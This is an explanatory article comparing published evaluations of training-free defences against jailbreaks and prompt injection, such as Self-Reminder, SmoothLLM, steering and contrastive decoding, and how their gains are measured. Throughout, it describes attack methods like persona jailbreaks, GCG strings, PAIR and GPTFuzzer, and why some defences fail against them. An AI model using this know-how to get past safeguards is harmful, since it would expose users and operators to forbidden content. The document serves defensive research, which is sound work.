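# Comparing reported gains from training-free defences against attacks on language models

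## What is a training-free defence, and how is its gain measured?

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule uses the scores to choose one. Developers of chat models train the model further to follow instructions and decline requests for harmful content, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. The resulting safety-trained model tends to refuse such requests, but it can still produce harmful text.

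Most chat applications also send the model a system prompt, which contains instructions that the operator places before the user's message. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show the source of each part. Safety training and system prompts change how likely different continuations are, but neither makes a harmful one impossible.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce content that its safety rules forbid. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical case in which ChatGPT refused to write a blackmail letter, but wrote it when the same request was placed inside a passage that assigned the model an unrestricted persona. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in security research, formally defines an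 attack as a transformation T that turns a harmful prompt P, which the model would normally refuse, into a jailbreak prompt T(P). The attack succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of P.

In a prompt injection attack, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, that divert the model from its user's task. The user's own request may be harmless. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, attribute the weakness to models following instructions regardless of their source.

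A training-free defence is a protection applied when the model is used, without updating its weights by gradient-based training. Its appeal is mostly practical, since retraining takes data, hardware and time, and customers of a commercial model usually cannot do it. An operator can change a prompt in minutes and change it back if it causes trouble. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 27 papers proposing or testing such methods, all of them later than ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In 22 of them, the aim was to reduce unsafe outputs or jailbreaks.

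### Where the defences intervene

Si and colleagues sort the methods by whether they act on the input, the model's internal state, or the output.

Self-Reminder, the defence that Xie and colleagues proposed, acts on the input. The operator's software puts a sentence before the user's message telling ChatGPT to be responsible and to avoid harmful or misleading content, followed by a request to answer responsibly. It leaves the message itself unaltered and repeats the reminder after it. The model answers the whole package in a single pass. Many jailbreaks work by putting the model into a "mode", so an instruction at the outermost level might hold it in a different one. With the reminders in place, the model again refused the blackmail request. The method needs access only to the input text, so it works on commercial models. Because it relies on language, it is sensitive to phrasing, and Si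 and colleagues warn that small changes of wording can make input-level methods steer too much or too little.

Internal methods change the numbers inside the network while it runs. At each token position the model carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Call it X. Activation steering looks for a direction in that space that corresponds to a behaviour, then pushes X along it. In the version that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, the preparation goes as follows. The researchers write a multiple-choice question and make two copies of it, identical except for the answer letter at the end. One letter matches the wanted behaviour, say refusing, and the other its opposite. They run both copies through the model and record X at a chosen layer, at the position of the answer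 letter. After doing this for many questions, they subtract the average for the negative copies from the average for the positive ones:

v = (1/|P|) Σ a(x) over x in P − (1/|N|) Σ a(x) over x in N

Here P and N are the sets of positive and negative examples and a(x) is the recorded activation. During generation, at every position after the user's prompt, the software then applies the update

X ← X + αv

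where α sets the strength of the push and a negative α reverses it.

Finding v takes only forward passes, the computation a model does when it reads text, and took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. On Llama 2 13B Chat, steering with α = 1 raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and α = −1 lowered it to 0.56. Those figures come from 50 multiple-choice questions with no jailbreak, so they show that the vector affects refusal, but not whether it would stop an attack. Panickssery and colleagues also found that large multipliers degrade the quality of the text. *TERM* (2026) adds to this family by modifying the residual stream during generation using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. All these methods need access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on models available only through a provider's interface.

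Output methods leave the network alone and alter its scores, or its finished text. Contrastive decoding is the main example, and Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, apply it to safety with a "reverse prompt", a system prompt rewritten to encourage bad behaviour. At each step the software runs the model twice on the same conversation, once under the normal system prompt s and once under the reverse prompt r. It then subtracts one set of raw scores, called logits, from the other:

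adjusted logit(y) = logit(y | s, x, text so far) − λ · logit(y | r, x, text so far)

In this formula, y is a candidate token, x is the user's request and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The software picks the token with the highest adjusted score, appends it to both contexts and repeats. Suppose "Sure" scores 5 under s and 6 under r, while "Sorry" scores 4.5 under s and 1 under r. Ordinary decoding picks "Sure". With λ = 0.5, the adjusted scores are 2 for "Sure" and 4 for "Sorry", so the answer begins with "Sorry".

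Zhong and colleagues report that ROSE raises safety scores, as judged by ChatGPT, by up to about 14 points over ordinary decoding. Their test sets consist mostly of harmful questions asked directly, and Si and colleagues' overview lists no adversarial-attack test for ROSE. This gain is therefore hard to compare with Self-Reminder's, which Xie and colleagues measured on jailbreaks.

Another common design, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), makes several copies of the incoming prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and collects the model's response to every copy. A checking function marks each response as a jailbreak or not, and the software returns a response that agrees with the majority. Attacks that append a machine-optimised string of characters usually fail when a few of those characters are changed, and the defence exploits this. Voting makes the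 more likely outcome even more likely. If each altered copy independently has an 80% chance of yielding a safe response, a majority of five copies is safe about 94% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the majority is safe about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single copy.

The other design is two-pass self-checking. In *LLM Self Defense* by Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), the model drafts an answer, and a second instance is asked whether the draft is harmful. When Llama 2 checked its own drafts, it wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless ones if the question came before the text, and 9% if it came after. Phute and colleagues describe the result as cutting attack success to virtually zero, but they measured the share of harmful drafts the checker caught. They used 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses per model, and picked the harmful ones for Llama 2 by hand. This gives a detection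 rate on chosen examples, not the success rate of an attack against the whole system.

Papers group and name training-free defences differently. Si and colleagues class two-pass self-checking as an input method because they see it as a multi-turn prompt, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, class it as "output reflection". Xu and colleagues put SmoothLLM among filters that act after generation, although its distinctive step is to scramble the input. An average "for input-level defences" may therefore cover different methods in different papers.

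Defences that share a name can differ in larger ways. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) implements Self-Reminder as a prefix drawn at random from several wordings. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a Self-Reminder baseline in which the model writes feedback on its last response after each interaction and carries that feedback into later prompts. The original Self-Reminder has no such memory. Yet the prompt template printed for this baseline is word for word the one printed for a plain, fixed safety instruction. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch in their own test platform, where the "perplexity filter" scores the model's candidate answers, while the filter in the paper they cite screens incoming prompts.

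### What counts as training-free

Si and colleagues count a defence as training-free only if it computes no gradients, either for the model itself or for an auxiliary part such as a guardrail. A gradient measures how a small change in each of a model's numerical weights would change its error, and training consists of computing gradients and adjusting the weights accordingly. The definition still allows a defence to change the weights by other means. ProFS, one of the methods they include, edits weight matrices directly, using a formula that removes directions associated with toxic text.

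Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) is hard to classify because it runs an optimization but never changes the model's weights. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) search for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of any request, makes the model likely to refuse harmful ones. The search starts from an initial string and a set of known jailbreaks. At each of many steps, the algorithm applies the jailbreak that works best against the current string, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a sample of them, and keeps the replacement that makes a refusal most probable. Once the search is over, the operator only has to add the finished string to each request.

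At that point RPO looks just like Self-Reminder, and *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) treats both as baselines that change only the input prompt. Hong and colleagues include RPO and GradSafe among their nine defences. GradSafe detects jailbreaks by the gradients they produce, so it computes gradients every time it runs. Neither RPO nor GradSafe would count as training-free under Si and colleagues' definition.

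Llama Guard is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Adding it to a system leaves the target model (the one under attack) unchanged, but someone had to train the guard, so whether it is training-free depends on whether that training counts. Zhang and colleagues test it alongside Self-Reminder and SmoothLLM as one of eleven defences. Xu and colleagues also list it with those two, but mark it as needing fine-tuning. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) counts input filters built on classification models as "inference-time" defences because they operate outside the model. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) also separates training-level from inference-time defences, and divides the latter by whether they act before, during or after generation.

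Much of the disagreement is about what "free" should mean. For an operator who cannot retrain the target model, RPO and Llama Guard are as usable as Self-Reminder, so the broad definition, which considers only the target model's weights, makes sense. For someone comparing research results, how each defence was prepared also matters. Zhou and colleagues tuned RPO's string against particular jailbreaks, so a test on similar jailbreaks favours it over a reminder that someone wrote by hand.

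The gradient rule only partly captures that difference, though. Xie and colleagues also assembled a separate training set of 370 jailbreak prompts so that a language model could automatically refine the wording of the reminder. This process uses no gradients, but it still fits the defence to examples of attacks. The data and computation used to prepare a defence are probably more informative than whether it counts as training-free.

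### From a harmful request to a success rate

Hong and colleagues write every measurement as a combination of a target model, an attack, a defence, a set of prompts and a judge. These and their settings make up the configuration, and changing any one of them can change the result.

One trial runs like this. The tester takes a harmful request from a prompt set, for instance the request for a blackmail letter. The attack rewrites it. The rewritten prompt goes to the defended model, meaning the target model with the defence wrapped around it, and out comes a text: perhaps a refusal, perhaps a letter, perhaps something muddled. A judge, which may be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person, then decides whether the text counts as a successful attack. In Xu and colleagues' definition the judge compares the output with the original request, because the attack may have disguised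 the rewritten version too thoroughly for anyone to match it to an intent. The verdict is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over N attempts with verdicts S₁ to S_N, the attack success rate (ASR) is their average:

ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

If 40 of 100 attempts succeed, the ASR is 40%.

That number alone doesn't measure the defence's effect, because the same attack might have succeeded 40 times without it. The tester has to run a matched comparison, repeating the trial without the defence and keeping everything else the same, including the prompts. *TERM* reports using identical prompts, decoding settings, limits on answer length and evaluation procedures in its runs with and without the defence.

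Adding a defence changes some outputs from harmful to safe, and it may change a few from safe to harmful, which Hong and colleagues call backfire. Matching outputs prompt by prompt shows the size of both groups. The change in ASR shows only the difference between them. A 40-point drop in ASR could mean that 40 of every 100 outputs became safe and none became harmful, or that 45 became safe and 5 became harmful.

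The prompts usually come from public benchmarks, and other benchmarks check what the defence does to ordinary use. Six of them recur:

- AdvBench is a collection of harmful instructions, widely used since the early work on machine-optimised attack strings.
- HarmBench covers a wider range of harmful behaviours, drawing partly on AdvBench, and comes with its own classifier for judging outputs.
- JailbreakBench is a shared testbed for comparing jailbreak attacks and defences on common prompts.
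- XSTest contains safe requests whose wording looks dangerous, with unsafe ones for contrast, and serves mainly to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.
- MMLU tests general knowledge and problem-solving with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- MT-Bench tests how well a model follows instructions in open-ended writing, usually with another language model giving the marks.

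### Points and proportions

Two common measures combine the ASRs with and without a defence into one figure. Defence gain is the ASR without the defence minus the ASR with it, in percentage points. Relative reduction is that gain divided by the ASR without the defence. Hong and colleagues report defence gain. Xu and colleagues report relative reduction under the name "defense success rate", which is easy to confuse with the "defense success probability" of Robey and colleagues. Defense success probability is the chance that the defended model gives a harmless response to an attack, and it involves no comparison with the undefended model.

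Suppose defence A lowers the ASR from 80% to 40%, and defence B lowers it from 10% to 2%. A has the larger gain, at 40 points against 8, but B has the larger relative reduction, at 80% against 50%. Published results show the same pattern. The table lists these two invented defences above the averages that Xie and colleagues report for Self-Reminder on four models. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

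| Defence and model | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Defence gain | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 50% |
| B (invented) | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 80% |
| Self-Reminder, ChatGPT | 67.21% | 19.34% | 47.87 points | 71% |
| Self-Reminder, GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 15.35 points | 77% |
| Self-Reminder, Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% | 17.07 points | 20% |
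| Self-Reminder, Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% | 9.20 points | 65% |

Self-Reminder's gain was slightly larger on Vicuna, an open model whose developers put little emphasis on safety training, than on GPT-4. Its relative reduction was much larger on GPT-4, where it stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had succeeded without it, compared with a fifth on Vicuna. Gain is the number of harmful outputs avoided per hundred attempts, which matters to someone expecting a known volume of attacks. Relative reduction comes closer to measuring how often the defence stops an attack that would otherwise succeed.

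Gain can never exceed the undefended rate, so any defence will show only a small gain on a model that already resists most attacks. Relative reduction is erratic when the undefended rate is small. For example, if two attacks in a hundred succeed without the defence and one succeeds with it, a difference of one attack produces a 50% reduction. If no attack succeeds without the defence, relative reduction is undefined.

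The gain in points and the relative reduction can move in opposite directions for the same defence. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023) tests Self-Reminder on two versions of ChatGPT. Self-Reminder lowered the average ASR from 66.4% to 28.1% on the 2023 version and from 52.1% to 20.2% on the 2024 version. The gain shrank from 38.3 points to 31.9 between versions, while the relative reduction rose from 58% to 61%. The paper's own defence, which tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, left an ASR of 3.6% on both versions. Its gain still dropped by about 14 points, only because the newer model resisted more attacks without a defence.

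This conflict cannot arise within a single matched comparison, because both defences start from the same undefended rate and dividing both gains by that rate does not change their order. A and B change places only because one started from 80% and the other from 10%, so their testers must have used a different model, attack, prompt set or judge.

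## How much do published tests of these defences differ?

Published tests of training-free defences differ in almost every part of their setup. AdvBench, the most popular safety benchmark, appears in only eight of the 27 papers that Si and colleagues surveyed. Someone choosing between two defences will usually find that they were tested differently.

### What the 27 papers tested

Most of the papers test defences against unsafe outputs or jailbreaks, but they use different prompts. Two use HarmBench, and both also use AdvBench. Six test safety on their own prompt sets, including the papers that introduced Self-Reminder, goal prioritization and LLM Self Defense. The benchmarks also differ in what they count as unsafe. HarmBench, for example, includes requests that would infringe copyright. A model that refuses to explain weapons but recites copyrighted song lyrics could do well on one set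 and badly on another, with or without a defence. The difference between two papers' ASRs is therefore meaningless unless the prompts match.

Only 11 of the 27 papers test against adversarial attacks. All seven papers on input-level methods do so, compared with two of the 13 on internal methods and two of the seven on output methods. Most of the evidence that steering makes a model safer comes from tests that ask harmful questions directly, as it does for ROSE.

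Tests of ordinary ability vary just as much. Ten papers use MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and eight use AlpacaEval, in which a language model grades open-ended answers to instructions. Three have no such test. A defence can make a model's longer answers evasive or garbled without affecting its multiple-choice answers, so a good MMLU score doesn't rule out damage that AlpacaEval might reveal. Five papers measure over-refusal, but only one of them, which introduces a steering method called AdaSteer, also measures resistance to attacks. For the other ten papers with attack tests, it is hard to tell how much of a fall in ASR came from recognising attacks and how much from refusing more requests in general.

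The most common target model is Llama-2-7B-chat, in ten papers, followed by the 13-billion-parameter version, in eight. Four papers test GPT-3.5 and two test GPT-4. About half of the 27 papers test no open model larger than roughly 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well their defences work on larger models. Llama 2 is also an awkward standard. In Si and colleagues' experiments, the undefended 7B version already refused 98.5% of HarmBench requests asked directly, so any defence could gain at most 1.5 percentage points.

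Eight papers report running time, and two of those also report memory use. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a defence with a larger gain simply used more computation. For example, Self-Reminder adds a few sentences to one request, while SmoothLLM runs the model once for every altered copy of the request.

SmoothLLM fits Si and colleagues' definition of training-free but is not among the 27 in the survey. It is still a useful case because other researchers have tested it under quite different conditions.

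### SmoothLLM from paper to paper

Robey and colleagues first tested how altering characters affects Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses a model's gradients to build a string of characters and appends it to a harmful request. They took strings that GCG had produced for two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, on AdvBench requests, and altered between 5% and 20% of the characters in each string by inserting new characters, swapping scattered ones or replacing a continuous block. With 10% altered, the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 1%. They report this result for insertion and block replacement in the main text, and for swapping in a caption.

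This experiment altered only the attack string and involved no vote. The full defence alters characters anywhere in the prompt, because the defender can't know where an attack string begins. Robey and colleagues report "near-zero" success rates against the full defence for two further attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, which also append optimised strings. Earlier work had reported success rates as high as 100% for attacks of this type on undefended models. If the undefended rates here were close to that, the defence lowered them by nearly 100 percentage points.

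Hong and colleagues found that SmoothLLM's average gain was 3.8 points on six models they reached through providers' interfaces, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 7.2 points on five open models they ran themselves. Its gains were much larger in three runs on two of the open models with GPTFuzzer, an attack that generates variations on existing jailbreak templates.

| Test | Target models | Attacks | Prompts | Judge | Result |
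|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, attack string altered, no vote | Vicuna, Llama 2 | GCG | AdvBench | Yes-or-no checking function | ASR below 1% |
| Robey and colleagues, full defence | A range of popular models | RandomSearch, AmpleGCG | AdvBench | Yes-or-no checking function | "Near-zero" ASR |
| Hong and colleagues, hosted models | Six, including GPT-5.2 | 16, averaged | 100, from three benchmarks | GPT-4.1-mini, shown only the output | ASR 26.5% to 22.8%, gain 3.8 points |
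| Hong and colleagues, open models | Five, of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 20, averaged | The same 100 | The same | ASR 37.9% to 30.5%, gain 7.2 points |
| Hong and colleagues, repeated runs | Qwen3-8B | GPTFuzzer | The same 100 | The same | ASR 93.7% to 60.7%, gain 33.0 points |
| Hong and colleagues, repeated runs | Llama-3.1-8B | GPTFuzzer | The same 100 | The same | ASR 100% to 82.7%, gain 17.3 points |

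The gains of 3.8 and 7.2 points differ slightly from the gaps between the printed rates, because Hong and colleagues average them over prompts that have a verdict both with and without the defence. The last two gains come from subtracting the printed rates.

The type of attack is the most likely explanation for much of the gap. Robey and colleagues' mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack string stops working once at least k of its characters change. Suppose a 200-character prompt ends in a 100-character attack string that stops working after five changes. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 20 characters, on average ten of them in the string. The attack would then fail in more than 99% of the altered copies, and a vote among them would almost never return a harmful response. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences has no string that a few changes would disable. If the model can still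 follow it despite the scrambled characters, the attack succeeds in most copies and the vote returns a harmful response.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) had already reported this weakness. It found that character-level changes work well against GCG but give only moderate protection against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. The paper proposes a rival method that changes the prompt but preserves its meaning, so the researchers had a reason to stress the older method's limits. Hong and colleagues had no such stake, and their low averages also suggest that the older method is limited.

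Their 20 attacks include GCG but not RandomSearch or AmpleGCG, and their version of GCG succeeded only 8.2% of the time on the undefended open models. Even if SmoothLLM had stopped all of those successful attacks, GCG would have added only about 0.4 percentage points to an average over 20 attacks. The average therefore reflects almost nothing of how SmoothLLM performs against the kind of attack Robey and colleagues designed it to stop.

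A lack of room for improvement does not explain the small gains, because the undefended rates allowed gains of up to 26.5 and 37.9 points, and other defences in the same test gained more than 20. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation. Hong and colleagues resampled their prompts to estimate the uncertainty of some results, and for another defence with a gain of 1.3 points, the 95% interval ran from 0.4 to 2.2. An interval of similar width around 3.8 would be well above zero. Results for a single model and attack are noisier. Over the three GPTFuzzer runs, the defended rate on Qwen3-8B had a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

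Part of the reason is that SmoothLLM also turned some safe outputs into harmful ones. This backfire affected 6.7% of attempts on the hosted models and 9.1% on the open ones. Adding these figures to the net gains shows that the defence made roughly 10 of every 100 outputs safe on the hosted models and 16 on the open ones, but backfire cancelled more than half of that benefit. On the hosted models, the defence gained more than one point in only 49% of model-attack pairs.

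The effects of the remaining differences between Robey and colleagues' test and Hong and colleagues' cannot be separated, because the models, prompts, judge and program code all changed at once. Any of these changes may have affected the result. For example, newer models might be better at reading scrambled text, which would weaken the defence. Testing that would require running the old attack strings on both generations of model, with the old judge and the same code.

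The defence's own settings are also partly unknown. Someone running SmoothLLM has to choose the number of copies, the percentage of characters to alter, the kind of alteration, the share of harmful copies that decides the vote, and the function that checks each response. Hong and colleagues list ten copies and 10% of characters, but their list of settings omits the other three. Robey and colleagues define three kinds of alteration, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), which builds on their method, describes two of them as key.

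A shared implementation would remove some of this uncertainty. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes SmoothLLM as one of five ready-made defences. All four of SmoothLLM's authors also worked on JailbreakBench, so this version is probably close to the original. But the benchmark also changes the requests and the judge. Only 18 of its 100 harmful requests come from AdvBench, and the judge that Chao and colleagues favour is Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt. Even if the code were identical, either change could therefore produce a different result for SmoothLLM.

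### One name, several methods

The "perplexity filter" varies more between papers than SmoothLLM, which works in broadly the same way wherever it appears. A text's perplexity is higher when a language model assigns lower probabilities to its successive tokens. In the filter that Hong and colleagues cite, a separate model scores each incoming prompt, and the filter rejects those with high perplexity. Strings of optimised characters usually score high.

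In their own version, the target model produces five candidate answers, and the software calculates the average loss per token for each. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the target model gave it. The software returns the candidate with the lowest average loss if that loss is at most 0.5, and otherwise returns a fixed refusal. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 61% per token.

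The first filter would probably catch an optimised attack string. The second ignores the prompt, and lets a harmful answer through if the model wrote it with enough confidence. Hong and colleagues measured a gain of 2.7 points for the second filter, which is not evidence that screening prompts works badly, though a reader who saw only the name and the number in a results table could easily think so.

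Their "output filter" is also unusual. It first checks the answer for phrases typical of a refusal and, if it finds none, replaces the whole answer with a refusal. It then searches the answers that pass this check for words such as "bomb" or "malware". The filter can therefore remove a helpful reply to a harmless question because the reply doesn't sound like a refusal. It had the largest gain of any defence on the hosted models, 23.8 points, but severely reduced performance on ordinary tasks. This result is weak evidence about filters that try to recognise harm.

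Abbreviations can mislead in the same way. Si and colleagues' survey uses ICD for both in-context defence, which places examples of refusals before the user's request, and a contrastive decoding method meant to reduce false statements.

Tests that use the same named attack can also report very different success rates. Si and colleagues' GCG prompts succeeded 58% of the time on undefended Llama-3.1-8B, while Hong and colleagues report an average of 8.2% for GCG across five models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The two teams used different prompts, search settings and judges, so a gain "against GCG" could be measured from either starting rate.

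### Which tests hold their settings fixed?

A paper can hold its settings fixed when it compares the undefended model with the defended one, and when it compares its own defence with the rivals it claims to beat. Some papers from 2026, including *TERM*, do the first carefully. The second is harder because the researchers must also reproduce the rival defence faithfully. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* and *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* use different versions of Self-Reminder, which shows how a rival defence can change even when the other settings stay the same.

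Shared benchmarks should make defences easier to compare, since one team runs them all. *PandaGuard* (2025) is the largest, with 49 models, 19 attacks and 12 defences. Hong and colleagues compared 12 earlier benchmarks and toolkits by what each holds fixed. All 12 at least partly record which prompts they used. Hong and colleagues give only four, including *PandaGuard*, full or partial credit for using the same decoding settings across target models. None requires the same helper model for every attack that uses one, although changing the helper can change how often an attack succeeds. None tracks individual prompts to show which outputs a defence made safe and which it made harmful.

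Hong and colleagues drew up these criteria themselves, and their platform meets all of them. Their scoring is also disputable in places. For example, they give JailbreakBench no credit for shared decoding settings, although Chao and colleagues describe a pipeline that standardises them.

Three studies test several defences under common conditions on a scale that makes them useful for the questions that follow.

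Si and colleagues re-tested seven published methods and the safety-oriented system prompt that came with Llama 2 on four models: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Three of the methods have two variants each, so every model has 11 defended versions. To test safety, the researchers sent 200 HarmBench requests and counted refusals by searching for set phrases. They then used GCG and another attack, AutoDAN, on only the three smaller models, because attacking the largest would have taken too long. They also measured truthfulness, bias, general ability and the resources needed to run each defence.

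Testing methods under the same conditions can itself produce results that differ from those in the original papers. DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers to make answers more truthful, did less well in Si and colleagues' test than in its original paper. They suggest this is partly because the original test put worked examples in the prompt and theirs did not.

Hong and colleagues first posted their study in October 2025, and the current text covers literature up to May 2026. It has the widest range of configurations: 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defences and three judges. Some attacks and defences need access to a model's internals, so not every combination is possible. The six hosted models allow 16 attacks and five defences. Counting "no attack" and "no defence" as settings too, the total is

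(6 × 17 × 6) + (5 × 21 × 10) = 612 + 1,050 = 1,662 combinations.

Each combination used the same 100 harmful prompts, which gave 166,200 outputs. The researchers used each model's most predictable decoding setting where they could and capped answers at 512 tokens. They ran each combination once, apart from the repeated runs described above.

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, but tested their five defences on only two of them, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Of the five, only Self-Reminder works without fine-tuning a model. The other four are Llama Guard, a detector that reads the target model's internal activations, a model that rewrites answers, and a method that retrains the target. Xu and colleagues report relative reductions, but multiplying these by the undefended rates, which they print separately, usually gives the approximate gain in percentage points. PAIR succeeded 79.5%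 of the time on undefended Mistral, and Self-Reminder cut that rate by 15%, a gain of about 12 percentage points.

| | Si and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences | 8 | 9 | 5, of which 1 needs no fine-tuning |
| Models tested with defences | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Attacks | 2, on three of the models | 20 | 13 |
| Harmful prompts | 200 from HarmBench | 100 from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench | HarmBench |
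| Main judge | Search for refusal phrases | GPT-4.1-mini, shown only the output | Judge model with a yes-or-no verdict |
| Main measure | Refusal rate and ASR | Defence gain | Relative reduction |

All three studies draw on HarmBench, two use the same version of Mistral-7B, and two include PAIR and GPTFuzzer among their attacks. Together they test 22 defences, but no defence appears in more than one study. Each study's results can be used to rank the defences it tested under its own conditions, but the other two studies cannot confirm the result for any particular defence.

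## How far does the gain depend on the model being defended?

The gain from a defence cannot exceed the undefended ASR. Si and colleagues tested goal prioritization, which puts a short safety policy and two worked examples before the request, against prompts produced by AutoDAN. On Mistral-7B, the defence cut the ASR from 76% to 0.5%. On Llama-2-7B, the ASR was 1% without the defence and 1.5% with it, or two and three successes out of 200 prompts.

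Goal prioritization did work on Llama 2, where it cut the success rate of GCG prompts from 39.5% to zero. Its gain against AutoDAN was small because AutoDAN rarely succeeded on the undefended model.

This headroom therefore depends on both the model and the attack. In tests by Hong and colleagues, 16 attacks succeeded on average 49.2% of the time on undefended DeepSeek-V3 and 4.7% on undefended GPT-5.2, so no defence could lower the GPT-5.2 average by more than 4.7 points. One attack, GPTFuzzer, succeeded 41.8% of the time on GPT-5.2 and accounts for more than half of that average. An average gain on GPT-5.2 therefore mostly reflects how well a defence handles GPTFuzzer.

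Headroom also explains some of the difference between hosted and open models. All five defences that Hong and colleagues ran on both groups gained more points on the open models, where more attacks succeeded without a defence. Back-translation, which reconstructs the user's prompt from the model's response, gained 27.7 points on open models and 22.0 on hosted ones, although its relative reduction was smaller on the open models (73% against 83%). JailGuard, which compares the responses to several altered copies of a prompt, gained 20.3 points on open models and 10.0 on hosted ones. Its relative reduction was also larger on the open models (54% against 38%), so headroom cannot account for all of the difference. The groups are not perfectly matched, because the open models faced four extra attacks.

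### Self-Reminder on two models

Xu and colleagues' tests of Self-Reminder are the clearest case of a defence's gain depending on the model. They ran it on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B against 13 attacks, and its relative reduction was larger on Llama for every attack. The gains in points below are approximate.

| Attack | Mistral: undefended ASR | Relative reduction | Gain | Llama 3: undefended ASR | Relative reduction | Gain |
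|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 60.0% | 1% | 1 point | 39.0% | 94% | 37 points |
| DrAttack | 25.0% | 0% | 0 points | 15.5% | 100% | 16 points |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 15% | 12 points | 37.0% | 78% | 29 points |
| MultiJail | 48.0% | 78% | 37 points | 47.0% | 95% | 45 points |
| GPTFuzzer | 85.0% | 70% | 60 points | 23.0% | 93% | 22 points |
| Average of all 13 | 61.9% | 31% | 22 points | 41.6% | 91% | 37 points |

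Self-Reminder gained more points on Llama than on Mistral against 11 of the 13 attacks, even though Mistral had more room to improve. Against GPTFuzzer, one of the two exceptions, the gain in points was almost three times as large on Mistral, although the defence stopped a smaller share of the attacks that had succeeded without it than on Llama.

Xu and colleagues think the reminder has less influence on Mistral because Mistral's safety training is weaker. A reminder to be responsible contains no information about which requests are harmful or how to decline them, so it can only make the model more likely to use what it has already learned. This explanation fits their overview of the models, which lists data cleaning, supervised fine-tuning and preference training for Llama 3 but only a system prompt for Mistral. Xie and colleagues' original results show a similar pattern, with a much smaller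 relative reduction on Vicuna than on GPT-4.

Llama Guard serves as a rough control in the same test because it doesn't depend on the target's safety training. Its relative reduction averages about 69% on Mistral and 58% on Llama 3, whereas Self-Reminder's is larger on Llama 3. Against PAIR, it stopped a quarter of the otherwise successful attacks on Mistral and none on Llama. The attacks on Mistral were evidently not harder to stop in general, which makes it more likely that Self-Reminder's weakness there has to do with how Mistral responds to the reminder.

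*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) adds some weaker support. Nakao and Takemoto gave 72 models harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, then tried Self-Reminder on the 17 that complied most often. It reduced compliance only modestly, as the safety-training account predicts for such models. However, they did not try Self-Reminder on the safer models, and their instructions were plain requests without jailbreaks.

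Other results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Self-Reminder stopped most of the GPTFuzzer and MultiJail attacks that succeeded against undefended Mistral, so the model had learned enough to refuse in those cases. Goal prioritization did even better on the same version of Mistral in the AutoDAN test. Its worked examples may supply something a bare reminder lacks, or the attacks in that test may have been easier to stop.

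Models also differ in ways other than their safety training. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports that, under one attack, goal prioritization held the ASR to 17.6% on GPT-5.1 and 11.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but left it above 85% on Mistral models and on GPT-4o, which has also had safety training. The paper attributes the difference to how models follow instructions. A model that gives the operator's instructions little priority over the user's could ignore a reminder even if it recognises harm well.

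The model's architecture may also matter. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) tests Self-Reminder on three diffusion language models, which fill in masked stretches of text instead of writing strictly from left to right. Against an attack designed for such models, the reminder left the ASR at about 70% on HarmBench requests and raised it on JailbreakBench requests for all three. These figures cover only one attack and include no ordinary model for comparison, so the effect of the architecture cannot be separated from that of the attack.

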